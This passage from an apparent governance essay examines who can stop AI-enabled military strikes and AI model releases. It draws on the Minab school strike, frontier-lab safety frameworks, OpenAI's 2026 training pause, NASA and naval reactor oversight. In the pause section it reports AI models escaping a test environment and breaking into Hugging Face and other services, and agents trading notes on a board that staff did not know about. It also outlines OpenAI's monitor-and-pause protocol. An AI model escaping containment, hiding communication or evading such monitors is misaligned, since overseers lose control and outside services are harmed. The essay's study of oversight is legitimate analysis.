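The memo's effect on the directive is less clear. The three-signature review is department policy, not statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive it. But under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive it, and the barrier removal team can appeal to the deputy secretary. The team also sits in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who must approve autonomous weapons before development. The under secretary is therefore responsible for both refusing unsafe weapons and speeding up AI adoption, much like the chief AI officers in civilian agencies.

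According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would write the existing review into law, taking it out of the board's control. The draft would also require ways for operators to stop a system and a central record of failures and near misses.

AI suppliers have even less power to stop an operation. The January memo called for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a company's models. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The June memorandum directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that a mission depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum leaves accountability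 with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The chain of command is therefore almost the only place an objection can come from during an operation.

### Senior offices with fewer people

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own purchases. The director's formal position is unusually strong, because the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and the director reports directly to the defence secretary and also to Congress.

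In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant, non-essential work that no statute required, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Its budget request for the following year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate committee wanted to make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work reliably.

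The director kept the rank, the reporting line and the legal duties. These help an objection reach the defence secretary, but engineers and analysts must first find the fault by attending tests and going through the data. An office with half the staff must watch fewer programmes or watch each one less closely. No public evidence yet shows that the office has missed a dangerous fault as a result, and the armed services still run their own tests. Supporters of the cut could fairly say that some of the lost work was duplication.

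The Pentagon made deeper cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths. In 2022 it had adopted a plan to place civilian-harm advisers in its commands, supported by a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In early 2025 it moved to close the centre, although the law required the centre to exist. According to press reports in March 2026, civilian-harm staff had been cut by about 90 per cent overall, and the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had fallen from ten people to one. Hegseth generally defends such changes by arguing that the military should concentrate on lethality and that earlier rules restricted soldiers too much.

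A single adviser who spent one minute on each of 1,000 targets would need nearly 17 hours without a break, whatever their rank. A general might find it easier to borrow staff, though, or to insist that the command strike fewer targets in a day. Other people in a command also estimate civilian harm, so losing the advisers does not necessarily end those estimates.

In both cases, the law protected the office's existence but not its size. A boss who can't abolish an overseer's office can still understaff it, leaving the overseer too busy to notice much.

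### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, and a later Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 children had died.

Press accounts agree that American forces fired the missiles in the mistaken belief that they were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school stood next to a military complex and had reportedly once been part of it. Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to TRT World, which cited a New York Times report on the first findings of a military inquiry.

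*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that CNN's three anonymous sources said senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the software for developing targets, and that the sources said officials ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder describes a missed note identifying the site as a school.

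AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes officials gave, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Its headline names only AI. The Washington Post (2026) had earlier reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, which could have misled a person or a machine.

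Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

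A person probably did approve the target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed so, but this was his opinion, not an account of the inquiry's findings. By late November the Pentagon had still not released those findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), despite pressure from Congress in July, which Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. KEYT, which carries CNN's reporting, reports that investigators gave the findings to Central Command in April and that an official attributed the delay to a need to examine failures going back years. Outsiders therefore can't tell who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they had to look.

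If CNN's sources are right, the warnings reached senior officials, so they did not fail only because they came from too far down the hierarchy. But we don't know the ranks of the people who raised them. A higher-ranking objector might have forced a new check or might have got the same answer, and a new check might have relied on the same outdated data.

The form of the warnings may matter more. An alert that lets the user continue is only advice, whoever wrote it. The command could instead have had a rule that removed a site from the strike list once the intelligence on it reached a certain age, until an analyst validated it again. People in a hurry would then have needed an analyst's approval, though a rushed analyst could still have approved the school.

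Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center until 2025 and had earlier called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. He said imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of checking a target. If using old images was normal, an analyst who objected to them at Minab would have had to challenge common practice as well as a superior.

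### When an objection takes an hour

Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of legal work, so seven lawyers would have to work for the full 24 hours.

Lawyers are under less pressure than the rate of strikes suggests, because they can review fixed sites before a war begins. Officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, says that the military reportedly added hundreds of locations to its lists in the weeks before the attack, and that each target came with a large amount of intelligence, some of it years old. Software can add targets much faster than a command can find people to read the files.

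A lawyer in that position can't examine every file closely, and for most targets will only look quickly at a summary prepared by someone else or by an AI system. If the summary wrongly calls a school a naval base, the lawyer has no reason to object, because the legal reasoning is sound and the error is in the facts. The lawyer could ask for newer images, but doing so for every target would halt the campaign, so the lawyer has to guess which few requests are worth the delay.

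Rank helps only within a narrow range of deadlines. Suppose checking a doubtful target takes 40 minutes. A colonel can then reach the commander in 5 minutes, while a captain has to go through superiors and needs 30. The colonel's objection arrives after 45 minutes and the captain's after 70, so the difference in rank matters only if the deadline falls between those times.

| Time until the strike | Colonel's objection | Captain's objection |
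|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| 1 hour | In time | Too late |
| 2 hours | In time | In time |

Promoting the captain would help only when the strike is between 45 and 70 minutes away. A shorter check, or a rule that the strike must wait while someone is checking, would help at both ranks. Raising the doubt through the lawyers' own chain helps little here, because each headquarters adds time.

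The same problem weakens the final human approval. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress such approval may not be enough to keep people in control. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official placed responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This responsibility gives operators a reason to refuse a doubtful target, but it doesn't give them the facts or the time to recognise one.

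The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope more AI will help, for instance by comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would take seconds and might well have flagged a school at Minab. But the software there reportedly already produced warnings, and somebody would still have to hold the strike while an analyst checked them.

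## Who can stop a model inside an AI company?

An AI company usually plans a release weeks or months ahead, so its overseers have far more time than a lawyer reviewing an air strike. Objecting is still hard because the people who want to go ahead include the chief executive, the investors and many of the overseers' colleagues. Overseers may also have to object long before a release, because a powerful model can do damage while the company is still training or testing it.

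### Who decides on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that might help to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

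The group only advises on releases. The chief executive can decide without it, and the framework states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or a delegate also appoints its chair and members, and members serve for one year. A member who objects too often may not be reappointed, so nobody would have to dismiss them. But employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, which makes it harder to override the group quietly.

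The group has more influence over how OpenAI classifies a model. A model with *High* capability in a dangerous field, such as hacking, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with *Critical* capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be. If the group finds a model Critical, it can ask the chief executive to keep that promise, which should be easier than arguing for a halt without one.

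Anthropic gives one person more power. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions about training and releasing models. The officer and the chief executive together judge whether the risks are under control. If a difficult case reaches them and they decide to release the model, they must first tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its directors. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, but if both must agree, the officer can veto the chief executive's decision.

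Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in 2024. A chief executive would find it hard to push out a co-founder, so Kaplan probably needs less formal protection than an ordinary employee would. But he also owns part of the company and helps lead the research he has to judge, which gives him conflicting duties, as the US government's chief AI officers have. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, so an officer who wants a pause now has a weaker commitment to cite.

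Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can be generally released only after a suitable corporate body accepts the *safety case*, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. Version 3, from September 2025, extended these reviews to some large internal uses. The previous version named several possible reviewers, including an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs include the chief operating officer. Because the framework requires approval, the release can't go ahead if the reviewing body doesn't respond. But the framework doesn't specify who appoints the members or whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind, or of Google, can override them.

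| Role | Level | Reports to | Who appoints them | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leaders from several departments | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | Advice |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Top executive | Board | Board | Decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit parent | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board | Veto, though accounts differ |
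| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior executive | Not specified | Not specified | Decides jointly, so possibly a veto |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Top executive | Board | Board | Decides jointly |
| Anthropic's board | Directors | Shareholders | Shareholders and the trust | No routine veto, but can replace the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside the company | Nobody in the company | Existing trustees | No direct veto, but elects directors |
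| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior staff | Not specified | Not specified | Required sign-off |

Few of these people are junior, but gaps in rank still separate them from the chief executive above them and from the model testers below them, whose reports they depend on.

### A committee that can say no

OpenAI's board safety committee became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI reorganise its business as a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation. According to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), both states made the committee's oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the agreements, he sits on the foundation's board. He is not a member of the company's board, but he can attend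 all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

Kolter is well placed to object. His main career is outside OpenAI, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. The agreement with California names Kolter, so OpenAI would struggle to replace him without anyone noticing. That gives him some protection, though less than a rule against removing him would.

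Accounts of what the committee can do vary. O'Brien writes that it can halt a release. Kolter himself describes a milder power, to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions but leaves reversing them to the board. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model.

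These descriptions differ most when the committee says nothing. If the committee has the final decision, the company must hold a model until the committee approves it. Under the framework, the chief executive's decision stands unless somebody reverses it, so the directors have to notice the problem themselves. They can require reports from the company's leaders, but managers left most of the dismissals out of the reports Wells Fargo's directors received. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

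Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call such an untested authority a claim, not a fact. The committee may still have intervened, because a veto that works may leave no public trace. If it asked for another safeguard and OpenAI released the model two weeks late, outsiders who didn't know the planned date would see an ordinary launch. Public evidence is therefore biased towards failures, as accident records are in aviation. Berman observed ordinary flights, but nobody has published a comparable study of AI companies' release meetings.

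In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had already criticised the industry in public, joined the committee. He helped to develop a standard method of training models with human feedback and left OpenAI in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he doesn't think AI companies, including OpenAI, are on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Someone with those beliefs and an independent reputation should have a low threshold for objecting. He also wants the world to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but they can't verify what the committee does in confidence.

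### Moving safety into research

Below board level, OpenAI spent much of 2026 moving its safety staff closer to its researchers. Sam Altman handed direct oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information. In July Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. Chen then told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

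The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes the new arrangement. Different senior researchers are responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and all report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

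The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a team. For a tester with bad news about a model, the reporting line matters more. It appears to run from one of these senior researchers to Jain, then to Glaese, then probably through Chen to Altman. Everyone from Glaese upwards is also responsible for getting new models built.

In arguing for integration, Chen says safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A reviewer who first sees a model the week before its release can do little except approve or delay it, and a delay is most disruptive then. One who helped plan the training might have prevented the fault with little effort. TNW adds that companies can easily file away a central risk team's warnings without acting on them. Dickinson's interviews with military lawyers also support Chen, because the lawyers thought that working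 closely with a unit made them more effective.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports directly to the company's leadership. Those military lawyers had a separate legal hierarchy, whereas OpenAI's safety staff now seem to share a hierarchy with the people they check, as the risk officer in Wells Fargo's retail bank did. Critics can also point out that OpenAI dissolved one team working on the control of very advanced AI in May 2024 and another, concerned with the company's mission, in February 2026. A third, which studied how ready the world was for such AI, broke up when its leader resigned in October 2024.

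Both sides may be right about different steps. Integration probably helps safety staff notice a problem early and raise it with someone who can fix it. It helps much less when the person they report to has heard the objection and wants to continue anyway.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union has taken a position on part of this dispute. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. For the most capable models, it asks companies to assign four responsibilities for large-scale risks:

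- *Oversight*, which would normally go to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- *Ownership*, which goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring*, which goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance*, which means checking that the whole system works and goes to someone like the head of internal audit.

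Under the code, a company is presumed to have done enough if it follows a particular version of this arrangement, in which the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. A vice-president of research and safety doesn't seem to qualify. OpenAI isn't necessarily breaking the code, because it could give the monitoring job to someone else or justify a different arrangement.

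OpenAI's public documents don't settle who can stop a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California. It makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risk under EU rules, but it doesn't name an executive to monitor risk. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

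Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes headings for both in its template for companies. A healthy attitude means, among other things, that staff can challenge decisions about risk without suffering for it. But the code gives no particular person a veto, so a company could follow it and still leave the final decision to its chief executive.

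### The pause of August 2026

The best evidence against the critics came within weeks of the reorganisation, when OpenAI stopped some of its own most important work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists several separate stops:

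- Straight after a security incident in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which could resume.
- For two weeks, it paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release.
- On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work involving Astra, an upcoming model.

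Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

Two events led to the pause. In the July incident, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

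The pause was expensive, and it came as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its rival Anthropic held that month that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Forkast reports that Glaese, who was responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI, told an interviewer that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". So an integrated safety organisation did not prevent OpenAI from stopping its own research, and may have made stopping easier.

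Nobody outside OpenAI knows who made the decision to slow down. The company's statement uses "we" throughout, and TNW notes that OpenAI has not named anyone. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and Altman or his delegate would have decided. Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety.

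Perhaps a tester raised the alarm and each boss in turn backed it, or perhaps Altman decided by himself after an embarrassing break-in and a letter from members of Congress. (OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.) Either way, the pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop when its chief executive agrees, but testing an overseer's veto would require a case in which he didn't agree.

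OpenAI also had some freedom in applying its own rule. Read literally, the framework requires it to halt all development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under strict new security requirements. The company could reasonably answer that these requirements were the missing safeguards, and that it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but was still rewriting it in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Somebody chose the lenient reading, and an overseer who preferred the strict one would have needed the authority to insist on it.

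OpenAI later concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company released Astra in early September, about four weeks after the first warning. If the board's committee has the final decision, it must have approved or at least allowed the release. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

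### Thirty minutes to rule out an alarm

Along with the pause, OpenAI announced a rule that depends much less on rank. It applies to any use of Astra with tools, and to reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as one called Sol can use tools.

1. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators, which check what the model did and, where possible, its reasoning.
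2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This is a *default to stop*, a rule that an activity halts unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. An engineer on a night shift who is unsure whether a model is safe can pause its training without proving that it is dangerous or persuading a director to lose a day. Because the company has told its staff to pause in this situation, doing so should also carry less personal risk than volunteering an objection.

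In an invented example, 100 serious alerts arrive, of which 10 are real, and the teams can settle half of each kind within 30 minutes. If runs continued unless someone confirmed the danger, the teams would pause 5 of the real cases and miss the other 5. Under OpenAI's rule, they clear only the 45 false alarms they can settle in time and pause the other 55 runs, including all 10 real cases. OpenAI's rule therefore catches 5 more real breaches but causes 45 unnecessary pauses.

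Unnecessary pauses could weaken the rule. After a few dozen of them, a research team with a deadline may start to judge alarms "conclusively" false on less evidence. Airlines have a similar problem with their rule on unstable approaches.

OpenAI also hasn't said what happens if the research team calls an alarm false and the security team isn't sure, or who may restart a paused run. The teams are "expected" to pause, which suggests that a person still has to do it. The rule also can't help if the detectors miss the problem. Forlini reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents had left one another notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

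At least one later alarm seems to have been handled badly. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until he resigned in October 2026. According to the article, after OpenAI had tightened its security, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model but didn't shut it down, and a person stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later, five times the 30 minutes allowed. This second-hand account is rather sensational and doesn't make clear whether the 30-minute limit already applied to that run. If it did, the teams either took far too long or first decided wrongly that the alarm was false. A system that paused the run automatically after 30 minutes would have avoided the delay.

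### "Culture is broken"

Robinson knew unusually well how OpenAI prepares its launches. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). By his own account, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After three and a half years, he was one of the company's longest-serving employees.

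OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson's main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He also thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup systems that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. But he wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

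Robinson's complaint, as the press reported it, is mainly about speed and habits rather than bosses overruling reviewers. A launch schedule can weaken oversight even if nobody overrules the reviewers. A reviewer who must finish a report before the next launch may have time to describe a model's risks, but not to ask whether the company should train models differently. Promotion might not have helped Robinson much, because he had already helped write the rules and still felt unable to change how the company worked.

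His account is that of one employee who left unhappy, and OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The August pause partly supports the company's side, since it did slow down before Astra's release. The News International also reports that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing. If that is right, the company has stopped itself more than once, though the article doesn't say who decided to cancel the model either.

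Shortly before Robinson's resignation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and leaking differs from objecting to a launch. But the researchers' former colleagues may not know exactly what the three did, and some may become more cautious about any dissent.

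## What authority would an AI overseer need to resist pressure?

An overseer can have one kind of protection and still be easy to push aside. The US Army's top lawyer was a three-star general but had no job security, and Boeing's delegated engineers had a veto but depended on Boeing for their pay. A few institutions have tried to give overseers several protections at once: the US Navy for its nuclear reactors, NASA after it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and the European Union for the people who check how companies use personal data.

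### An admiral with two employers

The director of the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is responsible for the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers. President Reagan set out the terms of the post in Executive Order 12344, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces:

- The director holds two posts at once, one in the Navy and one in the Department of Energy.
- The term lasts eight years, and the secretaries of both departments have to agree to end it early.
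- A naval officer who takes the post receives a nomination for admiral, the four-star rank.
- The director reports directly to the Navy's most senior officer and can go straight to either secretary.
- The director sets and enforces the safety standards for the reactors and has a say in choosing the people who run them.

Congress has written the order into law. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps it in force "until changed by law", so a president can't cancel it alone.

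A Navy secretary who is tired of hearing "no" therefore can't dismiss the director without persuading the secretary of another department, who has little to gain from the dismissal. But both secretaries work for the president, so the arrangement protects the director much less from a determined president than from an angry Navy secretary.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) held up the Navy's reactor programme as a model for NASA. By then the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out an accident rate above about one per 1,800 reactor-years. It doesn't show how much the director's position contributed, because the programme also trains its people relentlessly, sends headquarters staff to work in the field, and expects managers to look for objections when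 nobody disagrees.

The director is also an unusual overseer because the same office designs the reactors and decides whether they are safe. That looks like the combination of duties that critics dislike at OpenAI, but the fleet operates the ships, within limits the director's office sets. An admiral who wants a submarine at sea tomorrow can't relax those limits, and the director gains little from one more patrol.

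### The engineer who was "too low down"

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-chaired the team that assessed the damage.

NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011) explains that such an unusual strike should have led to a "tiger team", with set duties and a clear owner in the shuttle programme. Rocha's team never got that status. He emailed a manager to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but got no answer. His team then asked for satellite pictures of the wing.

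Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted pictures. She spent a day trying to find out who, failed, and dropped the request. *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (The Seattle Times, 2003) reports that she did not learn the engineers' names until weeks after the accident. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. *The Insider Who Knew* (Levin, 2008) reports that he was afraid of jumping the chain of command.

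On 24 January Ham told a meeting that the foam posed no danger to the flight, asked if there were any questions and waited three seconds. Rocha stayed silent. He later said he was "too low down here in the organization" and she was "way up here". She was at least two levels above him, according to a lecture on HSTalks. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

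Rank only partly explains Rocha's silence. He thought his team's analysis was competent and only suspected it might be wrong, which sounds more like self-doubt than fear. Phil Engelauf, who served on Ham's team, doubted that one person's silence in one meeting had doomed the flight. A more senior engineer would also have lacked a picture of the wing, though he might have found it easier to get one. Nobody knows whether pictures would have shown the hole or whether NASA could have saved the crew.

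Rocha also bore the burden of proof. He told Levin that everyone was in "prove it's unsafe" mode, assuming the shuttle was fine until somebody showed otherwise. He compared his position to hearing a car crash and having to judge how bad it was without looking out of the window.

After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but its head never got that authority, and the programmes still paid for many of the safety staff who checked them. In 2003 officials assured the board investigating the Columbia disaster that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality.

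### Technical authority after Columbia

The board wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to control the programme's technical requirements and decide when anyone could waive them, while programme managers kept control of cost and schedule. NASA set up an *independent technical authority* along these lines. *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (Rocha, 2011) reports that the director of engineering at the space centre in Houston also joined the mission management team, and that a dissenting engineer could appeal as far as the head of NASA.

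Rocha told Levin in 2008 that people were no longer so scared of emailing their superiors. By 2011 he was more worried. He warned that managers listen to everything just after an accident but become less receptive over time, and said they were no longer inviting dissent as strongly.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew came home. But only two of the first 113 missions had ended in disaster, so even if safety had not improved, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

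Boeing's Starliner capsule was a better test of the reform. In June 2024 several of its thrusters failed while it was carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. An investigation that NASA released in February 2026 found that the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to fly crews influence engineering decisions. Roberto (2026) quotes a passage describing how leaders kept signalling that they were ready to undock, which many people saw as premature and "dismissive of unresolved technical concerns". Michigan Public (2026) reports that NASA's head found the leadership failures more troubling than the hardware failures.

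According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, the panel also found that the agency did not declare a mishap during the flight. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, it was unclear for a long time who owned the risk and who could decide. Rocha's team had a similar problem in 2003, because without tiger-team status it had no owner in the shuttle programme.

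But NASA made the cautious choice in the end. It brought Starliner home empty in September 2024 and left the astronauts on the station until another spacecraft could collect them. The reforms did not keep schedule and programme goals out of engineering decisions, but they may have helped the objectors prevail before anyone was hurt. One near miss isn't enough evidence to tell how much the reforms contributed.

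### Data protection officers in court

EU law requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a *data protection officer*, who advises them on the law, monitors whether they obey it and deals with the regulator. The officer reports directly to top management, and nobody may tell the officer how to do these tasks. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. But the officer has no veto, and the organisation can reject the officer's advice.

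In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how far this protection goes. A German company had dismissed its data protection officer less than six months after she took the post, because it was outsourcing the work. EU law forbids only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks. German law goes further and requires a serious reason for any dismissal, and the lower courts had held that a reorganisation wasn't one. The CJEU allowed the stricter German rule.

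Under the EU minimum, someone like Dana, the hospital safety officer who lost her post in a reorganisation, has to show a link between the reorganisation and her objections. Under a rule like Germany's, the employer has to have a good enough reason, whatever its motive. German law also protects officers from dismissal for a year after they leave the role, so an employer can't simply move them to another job and then dismiss them.

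In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that national job protection must not keep a data protection officer in post if a conflict of interests prevents independent work. The officer in that case also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and the regional data protection authority had asked the company to remove him. According to JD Supra, officers may still have other duties that cause no such conflict. If the same principle applied to AI companies, one person could hardly run research and also hold the protected job of checking it.

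### Seven elements

These institutions and the records of pilots, lawyers and banks suggest seven elements of an overseer's authority. They repair different steps of a veto.

| Element | Steps it mainly repairs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority near the decision maker's | Voicing and reaching | Moderate, but weak for making a stop hold |
| Separate reporting line | Voicing and reaching | Moderate, mostly from case studies |
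| Removal protection | Keeping the post, and so voicing | Good that courts enforce it, thin on whether people then object more |
| Own staff and budget | Noticing | Moderate, from case studies |
| Access to information | Noticing | Strong that a veto fails without it |
| Second channel | Reaching | Mixed |
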